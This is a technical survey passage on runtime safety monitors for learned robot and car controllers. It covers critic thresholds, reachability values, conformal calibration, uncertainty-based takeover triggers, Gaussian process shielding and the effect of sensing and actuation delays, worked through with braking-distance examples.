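With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.3 on the critic's output triggers a takeover 11 steps before certain failure, since 0.9¹¹ = 0.31 and 0.9¹² = 0.28. Any chance above one in three of failing at the next step also triggers it, because 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The critic's output can be about 0.3 in both cases, so the monitor can't distinguish them.

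The mixing can also rank dangers in the wrong order. Suppose the car's brakes fail when it is 120 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. With steps of 0.1 s, the crash is 60 steps away and has the value 0.9⁶⁰ = 0.002. A 1% chance of failing at the next step has the value 0.009, more than four times that of the certain crash.

If a run ended at random with probability 1 − γ after every step, the discounted value Q would be the probability of failing before that end. At γ = 0.9, such a run would last about 10 steps on average, or one second for the car. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability of ever failing, which is easier to interpret but harder to learn.

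For a task policy that always holds its speed, the critic's threshold is equivalent to a time-to-collision threshold. At 20 m/s, the car covers 2 m per step, so the 0.3 threshold triggers a takeover 22 m from the obstacle. That is 3 m too late, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 moves the takeover to 26 m, which is enough to stop from that speed. At 30 m/s, the 0.25 threshold triggers a takeover at 39 m, but the car needs 56 m to stop.

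The lead time also depends on the length of a step. If engineers speed up the controller from 10 to 20 steps per second and keep γ and ε the same, the takeover comes half as many seconds before the crash.

### Which policy the estimate is about

The Bellman equation averages over the commands a′ that some policy would give, and the choice of policy changes what Q means. When γ = 1, Q is simply the probability of failure.

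Suppose the car is 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and its task policy never brakes. A critic of the task policy outputs 1, because carrying on leads to a crash. A critic of the backup outputs 0, because full braking needs only 25 m, so there is no reason to switch yet.

The values are reversed at 45 m when the task policy brakes at 35 m and the backup is the weak one from the last section, which needs 50 m to stop. The task policy's critic gives 0 because that policy will stop in time, and the backup's critic gives 1 because the backup would not. A monitor that compares the backup's critic with a fixed threshold takes over here and causes a crash at 6.3 m/s.

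A takeover condition should test whether rescue will still be possible one step later, and the backup's critic estimates this. A critic of the task policy predicts failures that may be far off, so the discount factor has to delay the takeover, which it does badly, as the speeds above show.

Discounting also affects the backup's critic. If the car holds its speed for one more step at 26 m and then brakes fully, it crashes 21 steps from now, so the value is 0.9²¹ = 0.11. Any positive threshold below 0.11 works here. A threshold of 0.3 would let the car continue to 18 m, and braking from there ends in a crash at 10.6 m/s. At 30 m/s and 59 m, the corresponding value is 0.02, because the crash under full braking comes later. A threshold that works at every speed must therefore be close to zero, where small errors in the network's estimate can determine whether the backup takes over.

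In Recovery RL, the critic estimates the risk of the combined system, in which the task policy acts until the next takeover. This is sensible because the monitor will still be there at the next step. But the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic all change during training, so the risk that the critic must learn to estimate also keeps changing. Thananjeyan and colleagues give no formal guarantee and say that this makes the analysis difficult.

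### Comparing the command with the backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a critic of the backup but compare two of its values. The monitor takes over if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η

where the second term is the value of letting the backup act now. The difference, which they call an advantage, is the risk that the policy's command adds.

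When the command is no riskier than a takeover, the monitor leaves the policy in control. In the 45 m example, both values are 1, so their difference is zero, and the policy stops the car in time. Wagener and colleagues point out that a plain threshold on Q can be far too conservative in such states because it keeps a useless backup in control.

Leaving the policy in control can still do harm when the difference is zero. At 24 m with full brakes, a crash is certain whatever the car does, so the undiscounted difference is also zero, but braking now would reduce the impact speed from 20 to 4 m/s. With γ = 0.9 the difference is about 0.03, only because braking delays the crash. A failure flag records a crash at any speed as 1, so designers who care about severity need a cost that increases with it.

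Their safety theorem bounds the discounted failure probability of the monitored system by

Q(start, backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ)

where σ measures how far the critic's estimate falls short of a safe overestimate. Each accepted command adds at most η to the risk, and a discounted run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. With an exact critic and η = 0, the monitored system is at least as safe as the backup would have been from the start. The backup doesn't have to be safe everywhere, only from the states in which runs begin.

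The bound weakens quickly. At γ = 0.9, a tolerance of η = 0.05 allows 0.5 of added risk, and limiting the added risk to 0.05 requires η = 0.005. The bound also covers only discounted failure, so a crash 100 steps into the run hardly counts.

The rule also helps in training. The least risky command available is never riskier than the backup's, so the monitor always permits at least one command. A policy penalized for each takeover can therefore learn to avoid takeovers and later run without the monitor. On a simulated running robot that had to keep one body part within a height range, a simple rule based on predicted height prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without the monitor. The researchers suspect that this rule sometimes blocked every command. Versions that planned several steps ahead were safe both with and without the monitor.

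### Worst cases instead of sums

A failure flag treats a pass at 1 cm and a pass at 10 m alike. A learned reachability value approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value, the smallest distance to failure on the best possible path. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives its step-by-step form, where ℓ(s) is the present distance and f(s, a) is the next state:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

Because near misses change V, training can learn from runs without any failure.

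The equation cannot be used for training as it stands, because it has false solutions. If ℓ never falls below −100, then V = −100 everywhere satisfies it, and training has no reason to leave that answer. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues (2019) with adding a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

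This version has exactly one solution, and each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the run continues, and notes that the solution approaches the exact value as γ approaches 1.

A discount factor γ below 1 moves the boundary where the value is zero. For the car at 20 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, the exact value is zero at 25 m. The discounted value is zero at about 21 m with γ = 0.98 and at about 12 m with γ = 0.9, because the run often ends at random before the car has used up its distance. A monitor that waited for V to reach zero would brake too late in both cases. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) raises this objection to some discounted formulations and proposes an operator that keeps the zero boundary in place.

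A critic can also estimate success. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted probability of reaching a known base set without a violation. If the base set contains the states where the car is stopped, the braking car has a value of 0.9²⁵ = 0.07 at 20 m/s on an empty road because stopping takes 25 steps. A threshold of 0.1 would reject that state even though it is safe. But under a fixed policy, the discounted value is positive in exactly the same states as the undiscounted one, so discounting doesn't change the result of testing whether the value is above zero.

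### Few failures to learn from

The main objection to all these critics is that they learn from failures, which are rare. Of the 20,000 records that Thananjeyan and colleagues collected for block lifting, 363 contained a violation, even though they added noise to the gripper's motion to topple blocks. The method still worked with 1,000 records, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate. A log of ordinary driving might contain none, and a monitor that works well prevents the violations that would add to the data.

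The critic's errors matter most at the boundary between safe and unsafe states. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the true undiscounted value jumps from 0 at 25 m to 1 just below it. A network trained on scattered examples turns this jump into a slope whose position depends on a few records. By the theorem of Wagener and colleagues, if the critic is wrong by up to 0.01 anywhere, σ can grow by 0.019, which adds 0.19 to the bound on failure at γ = 0.9. A low average error doesn't prevent this, because the bound depends on the largest error.

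This gets worse when the task policy is still learning. The monitor blocks commands whose risk the critic overestimates and permits those whose risk it underestimates, so a reward-seeking policy drifts toward commands that are more dangerous than the critic predicts.

One remedy is to bias the critic toward caution. Recovery RL trains two critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) learn a conservative estimate of risk and derive an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. The bias reduces missed takeovers but causes more false ones, and it slows learning if the monitor blocks states that the policy needs to explore.

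Wagener and colleagues' method had far fewer violations during training than a conservative critic, one of their baselines. But it also had a hand-designed backup and a cost that rose near the unsafe region, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the trigger.

Reachability values only partly solve the problem. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they also need many samples for a good estimate, which are hard to collect when a robot can make only a few attempts.

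### Calibrating the threshold on held-out failures

Recovery RL's thresholds came from trial and error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error rates to any predictor, can set them from data instead. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates its intervention threshold on sequences of commands that had led to a spill. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, follow a similar procedure:

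1. Set aside n commands after which the backup could not prevent a failure. The critic must not have trained on them.
2. Compute the critic's risk score for each.
3. Choose the tolerated miss rate δ and set the threshold to the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.
4. Take over whenever a command's score reaches the threshold.

If the next dangerous command is statistically interchangeable with the n collected ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking. It therefore falls below the threshold with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. This bound holds even if the critic is poor, though a poor critic causes more false takeovers.

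For a miss rate of δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 failures, which is 49 for 2% and 999 for 0.1%. The rate applies per dangerous command, not per trip, so if a policy proposes 50 dangerous commands on a trip and the misses are independent, a 2% miss rate gives a 64% chance of at least one missed takeover.

Mootz and colleagues tested what such a bound fails to show. In their simulation, a ball moves through a maze with one randomly placed block, whose position is visible only in the camera images. A world model plans the ball's moves. This network compresses the images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. The backup controller brakes the ball. They compared three ways of using safety labels, all calibrated to δ = 2% on 598 failures.

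| Where the safety labels enter | All dangerous commands missed | Those caused by the block missed | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of the unchanged world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| The world model's own training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| A separate network that processes the images for safety only | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three meet the bound, within sampling error. But the first world model's compressed description left out the block, because its training never required it. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same command was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The monitor on the first world model classified both scenes the same way in every pair. It still met the overall bound because most failures were collisions with walls, which it could predict. Calibrating separately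 on each kind of failure would expose the problem but requires enough failures of each kind.

Without a monitor, the planner reached the goal in 72% of the episodes where that was possible, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the separate safety network it reached the goal just as often, and collisions fell to 7%. With the other two monitors there were even fewer collisions, but the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals.

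The main weakness is that the method assumes interchangeable data. The calibration used random commands, but a planner chooses its commands for a purpose. Mootz and colleagues leave planned commands to future work.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates on whole runs. If k of N test runs fail, it bounds the probability that a new run fails by (k + 1)/(N + 1). This bound holds on average over many test sets, but it can be too low for a single set. For example, a system that fails 2% of the time has a 14% chance of passing 99 runs without a failure, which would give a bound of 1%.

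Calibration can also set how much safety margin a robot should leave. *AnySafe* (2025) labels failures by their distance from a forbidden position and adjusts the threshold on a single learned value, so a wider definition of failure enlarges the unsafe set without retraining.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) drops the assumption of interchangeable data. After each step, its monitor compares the learned reachability value predicted for the last command with a new estimate based on the state that followed, and stores the shortfall. It then adds a high quantile of the past shortfalls to the takeover threshold. If recent predictions were too optimistic too often, the monitor chooses a higher quantile and the backup acts sooner. Otherwise, it chooses a lower quantile and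 the backup acts later.

The method guarantees that, in the long run, the predictions are too optimistic by more than the stored margin in at most a share α of steps. The share can exceed α early on. With the researchers' learning rate of 0.05 and a starting level of 0.2, the bound at α = 0.2 is 37% after 100 steps and 22% after 1,000.

The guarantee also covers only how well the critic's estimates agree with each other, because the later estimate comes from the same network. If the network misses an obstacle both before and after the step, there is no measured error, and the threshold stays low until the crash. Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft and do not claim that the backup is safe.

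In a simulation of a car steering around two obstacles, the adaptive monitor did better than a fixed threshold in all four test conditions. With random disturbances to speed and steering, the learned value fell below its limit in 2.4 of about 600 steps per run with the adaptive monitor, compared with 3.4 with the fixed threshold. The backup acted in 25.7 steps per run with the adaptive monitor, compared with 18.2 with the fixed threshold. Both versions reached every goal.

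The second test used a car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles using only images, over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. There were 140 unsafe steps per run with the fixed threshold and 36 with the adaptive one, and the backup was in control for a similar time in both cases. A step again counts as unsafe when its learned value is low, whether or not the car hits anything. The task policy reached 5.9 goals per run on its own, but only about 1.2 with either monitor, when the backup was in control for more than 40% of the steps.

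## Triggers based on uncertainty

A safety critic can be badly wrong about states that are rare in its training data, and its output does not show when this happens. Some monitors therefore measure uncertainty and hand control to the backup controller when it exceeds a threshold.

A trigger can use uncertainty about which command the task policy should give, whether the current input resembles the training data, or where the system will go next. Each kind of uncertainty can be high while a car is safe and low just before it crashes.

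| Uncertainty about | Usual measure | High, but the car is safe | Low, but the car crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's command | Spread among the commands of several networks | The networks disagree about which side of a pothole to pass, 200 m from the obstacle | All the networks mistake the obstacle for a shadow and hold speed at 26 m |
| The input | Distance from the training data | The car is parked in the first snow its camera has recorded | The street is familiar, but ice that the camera cannot see covers it |
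| Where the car will go | Spread of the predicted positions | Gravel makes the stopping distance uncertain by 10 m, and the obstacle is 200 m away | The model assumes dry-road braking on a wet road and predicts a narrow range of stopping points |

A car moving at 20 m/s with 26 m left to stop has to brake immediately, but a monitor that measures only disagreement between the networks does not trigger, because their outputs agree.

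Disagreement between the networks is more useful as a trigger if the monitor checks what each proposed command would lead to. At 200 m, the car stays recoverable whichever command it carries out, so the disagreement doesn't matter. At 27 m, it stays recoverable if it holds its speed but not if it accelerates, so a network's proposal to accelerate is a good reason to take over.

### Deciding when a learner may drive

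Several well-known uncertainty triggers come from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert driver. A network trained only on the expert's drives makes small errors that take it to states the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow. DAgger addresses this by letting the network drive some of the time and recording what the expert would have done in the states it reaches. This requires deciding when the network may drive.

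SafeDAgger, introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold, and gives the expert control if so. In a racing simulator, a learner trained only on the expert's drives did not drive well alone, but it drove without failure when the second network could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic.

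The rule compares only steering, not braking. On a straight road with an obstacle ahead, a learner that never brakes steers the same way as the expert, so the rule would leave it in control until it crashed.

Including the brake would not be enough, because the same difference in commands can be harmless in one situation and cause a crash in another. At 20 m/s, braking at 7 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² doesn't affect safety 200 m from an obstacle, but at 25 m it means hitting the obstacle at 7 m/s. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) raises this objection to a fixed threshold and adds a second condition. It trains several networks on the same task and lets the learner act only if their average command is close to the expert's and the networks agree with each other.

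The reasoning is that experts avoid danger, so states that the expert's drives don't cover are more likely to be dangerous. Networks trained on the same examples tend to give similar outputs near those examples and different outputs far from them, so their disagreement is a rough measure of danger.

Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, with thresholds set so that each let the learner act in the same share of states. With the agreement condition, those states were close to the training data. With the closeness condition, they were scattered, and some were in dangerous regions where the learner's command matched the expert's by chance. On a simulated running robot, the agreement condition also produced a better learner for the same loss in the combined system's score. That score measured running performance, as they had no strict definition of safety for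 this robot.

They admit that their method involves a "conflation of safety and familiarity". If a task often requires the expert to pass close to danger, the networks will agree in dangerous states. A rule based only on disagreement also doesn't limit how far the learner can depart from the expert when the networks agree, so they kept both conditions. The closeness condition needs the expert's command whenever the networks agree, which is easy for a program to supply but tiring for a person. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a method for fast-moving systems, still uses the two-part rule as its baseline.

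### Novelty, risk and a budget for interruptions

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a learned estimate of risk for states that are familiar but dangerous. The robot calls a human supervisor if its networks disagree too much or if a critic estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. In the paper's examples, a gripper moving through free space can depart far from the supervisor's command without harm, while a robot bringing a fork to someone's mouth needs precision even if it has done so many times.

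The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold at the value that 1% of the states visited so far exceed. This avoids tuning by hand, but the thresholds then depend on the supervisor's time rather than on the danger. If the robot moves from foam blocks to glass ones, the thresholds stay the same unless its novelty or risk scores change. The critic also estimates whether the task will succeed, not whether the robot will cause harm, and a robot can fail a task without harming anything.

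The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to place a ring over a peg. The success rates below are for the trained robot, first alone and then with a supervisor on call.

| Trigger used | Success alone | Success with help | Human commands per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |

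Both signals seem to help, but less of the gain comes from better timing than the table suggests. The robot with both triggers received more than five times as many human commands in training as the one with only the novelty trigger, so it also had more examples to copy. Twenty successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

### Robots that fail consistently

Recent robot policies have the same problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tests a monitor that raises an alarm when a policy's behavior is inconsistent over time. The monitor caught only 12% of failures in which the robot steadily carried out the wrong action, such as putting a cover in the wrong place. Adding a vision-language model that interprets video of the robot greatly improved detection. On the cover task, the best combination caught 88% of these failures and raised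 a false alarm in 11% of successful runs.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot commands. It combines two signals that take little compute, LLMD and ACC. LLMD tends to detect failures earlier but less accurately than ACC, and does better when the robot keeps retrying a failed action or falls back on default movements that don't fit the scene. Each signal worked well on some tasks, but only the combination was reliable across tasks. These monitors detect that a task is going wrong, which is enough to stop a robot arm and call someone, but they don't estimate whether a backup could still prevent harm.

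### Turning uncertainty into distance

Uncertainty about where the system will go is the easiest kind to connect to recovery. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) makes this connection for a robot with unknown equations of motion, using a Gaussian process. This statistical model predicts an average and a standard deviation for each input. The standard deviation is small near recorded data and grows away from it.

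The monitor extends the rollout check of model predictive shielding, with a learned model and a range of possible states in place of a single path:

1. One Gaussian process for each state variable learns from recorded steps how that variable changes.
2. From the current state, the monitor predicts one step under the task policy and up to N steps under the backup controller.
3. At each predicted step, it computes an average state and the spread around it. The uncertainty from one step feeds into the next. The true distribution has no simple formula, so the monitor replaces it with a normal distribution (a bell curve) of the same average and spread.
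4. It draws an ellipsoid around each average, large enough to contain the true state with the required probability.
5. The task policy acts only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the backup's invariant set. Otherwise the backup acts.

The task policy keeps control only if the state is recoverable within N steps with probability at least 1 − ε_t, where ε_t is the risk allowed at step t.

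Suppose the model predicts the car's stopping point with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and ε_t is 0.001%. A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by more than 4.26 standard deviations with that probability, so the car needs 2.1 m of extra room. At 20 m/s, it may hold speed for another step only if it is at least 29.1 m from the obstacle, which covers 2 m for the step, 25 m for braking and the 2.1 m margin. If the model had been trained on little braking data and the standard deviation were 5 m, the monitor would take over at about 48 m. More uncertainty makes the monitor take over earlier, but at 200 m neither standard deviation would trigger a takeover.

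### The risk budget

The total guarantee comes from the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If the risks ε_t over T steps add up to ε, the chance of any violation during those steps is at most ε. A total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps therefore allows an average of 0.001% per step.

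For the car, 1,000 steps last only 100 s. Keeping the total to 1% over an hour, or 36,000 steps, allows 0.000028% per step. This raises the required margin from 4.26 to 5.0 standard deviations, or from 2.1 m to 2.5 m. Without a time limit, the allowances must shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. Goodall suggests ε/((t + 1)²π²) for step t. With the same 1% total, this gives a margin of about 7.1 standard deviations, or 3.5 m, after an hour.

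These margins grow slowly only because a normal distribution has thin tails. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, the best bound based on the average and standard deviation would require a margin of 316 standard deviations for a 0.001% risk, or 158 m for the car.

Sampling avoids the normal approximation but takes far more computation. To certify with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.001%, the monitor would need to simulate about 460,000 paths for each decision without a single failure. Goodall gives 46,000, which corresponds to a risk of 0.01%. The safety bounds reported for the experiments, such as 98% over 200 steps, also mostly fit 0.01%, although the accompanying text gives the tolerance as 0.001%.

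### What the Gaussian process guarantee assumes

The designer must already have a backup controller and an invariant set in which that controller keeps the system safe despite disturbances. Each run must start in that set, and the system's behavior must not change too abruptly from one state to the next. The other two assumptions are harder to check.

One assumption of the proof is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model is well calibrated, meaning that the true next state stays within a known multiple of the predicted spread. The total risk is limited to ε only if the model is well calibrated, so with ε and δ both at 1%, the chance of a violation is up to 2%.

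The other assumption is that the normal approximation is accurate. Goodall tested it with 5,000 simulated paths per task and found that it mostly held for balancing a pole on a cart. On the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the predicted distributions were measurably lopsided in most of the later steps. That many paths can reveal a small asymmetry that may not matter, but they are too few to check the tail, because an event with a probability of 0.001% would usually not occur even once.

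The budget is also incomplete because the monitor sizes each ellipsoid with the formula for a single variable. That formula is right for one straight boundary at one moment, but a recovery path has to stay within several boundaries at every predicted step. With four boundaries and 20 steps, the union bound allows a risk up to 80 times higher per decision, or 0.08%. Over 1,000 steps that adds up to 80%, which is almost no guarantee. The actual risk is probably much lower, since a path is rarely close to every boundary at once. Dividing ε_t among the 80 checks would fix the proof and raise the car's margin only from 2.1 m to 2.6 m.

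### The Gaussian process experiments

Goodall compared the method with four others on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, the shielded policy was safe in every test. Two methods that only penalize violations during training often earned more reward but were usually less safe. On a task that rewarded moving a cart while keeping its pole upright, one of them scored 152 and stayed safe 98% of the time, while the shielded policy scored 31.

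The other two were versions of model predictive shielding and were also always safe. Their problem was easier because they had the exact equations of motion and no noise. Among the methods that were always safe, the new one had the highest reward on five tasks and tied for it on two more. On three of those five, its lead was small compared with the variation between runs.

Violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated. The robot has to act to collect the data that calibrates the model, so the guarantee is missing when the policy is least trained. A designer could let the backup controller run the robot at first, but the data would cover only the states that the backup visits.

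In the hardest task, controlling a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, the monitor gave control to the backup controller at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for that, but the learned policy never acted. The invariant set was too small to contain the states the robot normally moves through. The set was also estimated from simulations, 256 for each candidate size, rather than proved to be invariant. Even 256 simulations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

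### False alarms add up

Any threshold on uncertainty will sometimes trigger in a harmless state. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per check will cause a false takeover about every 5 s if the monitor makes 20 independent checks a second.

Waiting for five alarms in a row reduces the chance of a false takeover at each check to 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and raises the average time between false takeovers to about 16 years. The fifth check comes 0.2 s after the first. A car moving at 20 m/s covers 4 m in that time, so the monitor has to start checking for danger at least 4 m earlier.

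The delay is longer if the monitor sometimes misses real danger. The table compares three rules, assuming each check detects the danger with 90% probability.

| Takeover after | Average time between false takeovers | Chance of a takeover within 0.2 s of the first check in real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 5 s | More than 99.99% |
| Three alarms in the last five checks | 2.4 hours | 99% |
| Five alarms in a row | 16 years | 59% |

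With five in a row, a single miss restarts the count, and the average delay rises to 0.3 s, or 6 m of travel. Three out of five is faster, but a false takeover every 2.4 hours would still be too often for a car that brakes hard each time.

The calculation assumes that successive checks are independent, which is rarely true of camera images taken 0.05 s apart. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one image usually does in the next. Suppose false alarms still make up 1% of checks but come in runs of 20, each lasting a second. A run then starts every 100 s on average, and each run causes a false takeover under all three rules. Repeated checks filter out random sensor noise but not systematic errors. A false-alarm rate per hour of real driving is therefore more informative than a rate per check.

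### When the monitor and the policy are wrong together

The monitor's errors are more dangerous when they correlate with the policy's. Suppose the policy fails to react to one obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If the errors are independent, both fail on one obstacle in 100,000. But if 10% of the policy's failures have a cause that also makes the monitor miss the obstacle, both fail on about one in 9,200.

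SafeDAgger's monitor is especially vulnerable to this because it receives the output of the last image-processing layer of the network it supervises, not the camera image. If that output has lost the information about the obstacle, the monitor cannot recover it. Zhang and Cho argue that training the monitor on a separate set of examples makes it more robust, but those examples came from the same expert on the same tracks.

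The networks in an ensemble can share errors because they usually have the same design and learn from the same drives, or from random samples of them. If none of those drives includes a stationary obstacle, all the networks may learn to hold speed on a road that looks clear. They would then agree because of their similar training, so their agreement would not be evidence that holding speed is safe.

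*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that predict the consequences of their actions. It warns that shared representations and data cause components to fail together, and that a planner can favor actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. Goodall's design is vulnerable to this problem because the task policy trains on runs simulated by the same Gaussian processes that the monitor uses to certify it. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, the policy can learn to brake late and the monitor can approve it. A well-calibrated model would limit the error, but the proof only assumes that the model is calibrated.

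Giving the monitor a separate sensor removes some causes of failure that it shares with the policy. Radar can detect an obstacle that a camera network has mistaken for a shadow, and a braking rule based on radar needs no learned model. But if both the policy and the monitor assume dry-road braking, both fail on a wet road despite the extra sensor. Measuring how often they fail together requires testing the monitor on cases where the policy fails, because a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous situations overall may catch far fewer of those.

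## How early to switch: sensing, computation and actuation delays

In most of the examples so far, the car brakes at full force as soon as the monitor triggers a takeover. In a real car, several steps have to happen first, and the car keeps moving during them. The table lists these steps for a car at 20 m/s, with invented but plausible worst-case times.

| Source of delay | What happens | Longest time | Distance covered |
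|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and estimation | A sensor measures the obstacle, and software turns the readings into a distance and a speed | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Interval between checks | The danger arises just after one check, and the next has yet to start | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Computing the check | The monitor evaluates the switching condition | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| The switch | The backup's command replaces the policy's and reaches the brakes | 0.05 s | 1 m |
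| Actuator response | The brakes build up force | 0.20 s | 4 m |
| Total | | 0.50 s | 10 m |

The times are maximums because a guarantee has to hold even when every step takes its longest at the same time. A monitor that waits for repeated alarms adds more intervals to the total delay. This example assumes the brakes do nothing for 0.2 s and then act fully. Real braking force builds up gradually, and a steady build-up over 0.4 s adds about as much stopping distance as a 0.2 s pause.

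If the total delay is Δ and the car holds its speed, the backup succeeds when

d ≥ vΔ + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, a 0.5 s delay raises the required switching distance from 25 m to 35 m. If the monitor does not account for the delay and takes over at 25 m, the brakes engage 15 m from the obstacle and the car hits it at 12.6 m/s.

The lead time is how long before the predicted violation the monitor must trigger the takeover. Dividing the distance by the speed v gives Δ + v/(2a), which is 1.75 s at 20 m/s.

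### What the task policy does before it loses control

The task policy may not hold its speed during the delay. If it can accelerate at up to p, the worst case is

d ≥ vΔ + ½pΔ² + (v + pΔ)²/(2a)

This is the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance for a stationary obstacle, with the whole delay as the response time. For p = 3 m/s², the required distance at 20 m/s rises to 39.3 m. Of the extra 4.3 m, the car covers 0.4 m during the delay and needs the rest because it starts braking from 21.5 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

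| Speed | Distance with no delay | With 0.5 s delay, holding speed | With 0.5 s delay, accelerating | Lead time, holding speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 11.25 m | 13.6 m | 1.13 s |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 35 m | 39.3 m | 1.75 s |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 71.25 m | 77.4 m | 2.38 s |

Delay accounts for a larger share of the stopping distance at low speed, because the distance travelled during the delay grows with speed while the braking distance grows with speed squared. With a 0.5 s delay and a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², the two distances are equal at 8 m/s. Below that speed, the car travels farther during the delay than while braking.

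The 39.3 m figure assumes that the engine keeps accelerating the car until the brakes act. If the switch also cuts the engine, the policy can accelerate the car for only the first 0.3 s, and the required distance falls by 1.7 m to 37.6 m. Cutting the engine is easier than speeding up the brakes.

### Testing the state at the end of the delay

Assuming the worst command for the whole delay is often too cautious, because the monitor can keep a record of the commands it has already sent. Suppose a new command takes effect 0.4 s after the measurement behind it and then controls the car for one 0.1 s step. With a 0.1 s control step, four earlier commands have yet to take effect. The standard remedy is to predict where they will take the car:

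1. The monitor starts from the latest measured state.
2. It applies the four stored commands to its model of the car, in order. The result is the predicted state at the moment when the new command takes effect.
3. It tests the policy's new command from that state, as it would without a delay.
4. It stores the command it sends and discards the oldest one.

If the four stored commands and the new one all hold speed, the monitor allows the new command at distances down to 35 m. If the new command accelerates the car instead, the limit is 35.8 m, compared with 39.3 m if the monitor assumed the worst about the stored commands too. If the last four commands each braked at 6 m/s², the policy may hold speed for the next step from as close as 28.6 m. Prediction doesn't shorten the delay, but with it the monitor has to assume the worst only about commands it has not yet seen.

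Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, added state prediction to the backup control barrier function, which limits how fast the margin h along the simulated backup path may fall. When commands are delayed, a new command cannot change how fast h is falling now, so the filter applies the limit at the state predicted for when the command takes effect.

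Their theorem guarantees safety if the model is accurate, the delay is a known, whole number of control periods, and the system starts far enough inside the recoverable set to stay there until the first command takes effect. If the system leaves the set before then, no controller can keep it safe.

### When the delay or the model is wrong

If the monitor allows for a 0.5 s delay but the true delay is 0.7 s, the backup controller takes over 35 m from the obstacle, but the brakes don't act until the car is 21 m away. The car then hits the obstacle at 8 m/s.

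The effect of a model error grows with the delay. Suppose the road slopes down and adds 1 m/s² of acceleration that the model leaves out. The extra speed and distance reduce the margin by 1.4 m over a delay of 0.5 s and by 3.1 m over 1 s, even if the brakes then work as expected. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) also notes that a longer delay typically means a larger prediction error.

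Researchers disagree about how easy it is to know a system's delay. Singletary and colleagues consider input delay relatively easy to identify, and object that filters designed for a range of delays lose performance. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), however, states that the exact delay and dynamics are seldom known in practice. Both can be right, depending on the source of the delay. A fixed computing time is easy to measure, but a brake's response changes with temperature and wear, and a wireless link can slow down at any moment.

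The usual fix is to add a margin to the barrier condition to cover the largest possible prediction error. The 2026 method treats the error as a bounded disturbance and adds a term for it, so its guarantee depends on the bound being correct. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) estimates the delay during operation and bounds the prediction error that any remaining mistake in the estimate could cause. The guarantee starts only after one full delay has passed, because no command can take effect before then.

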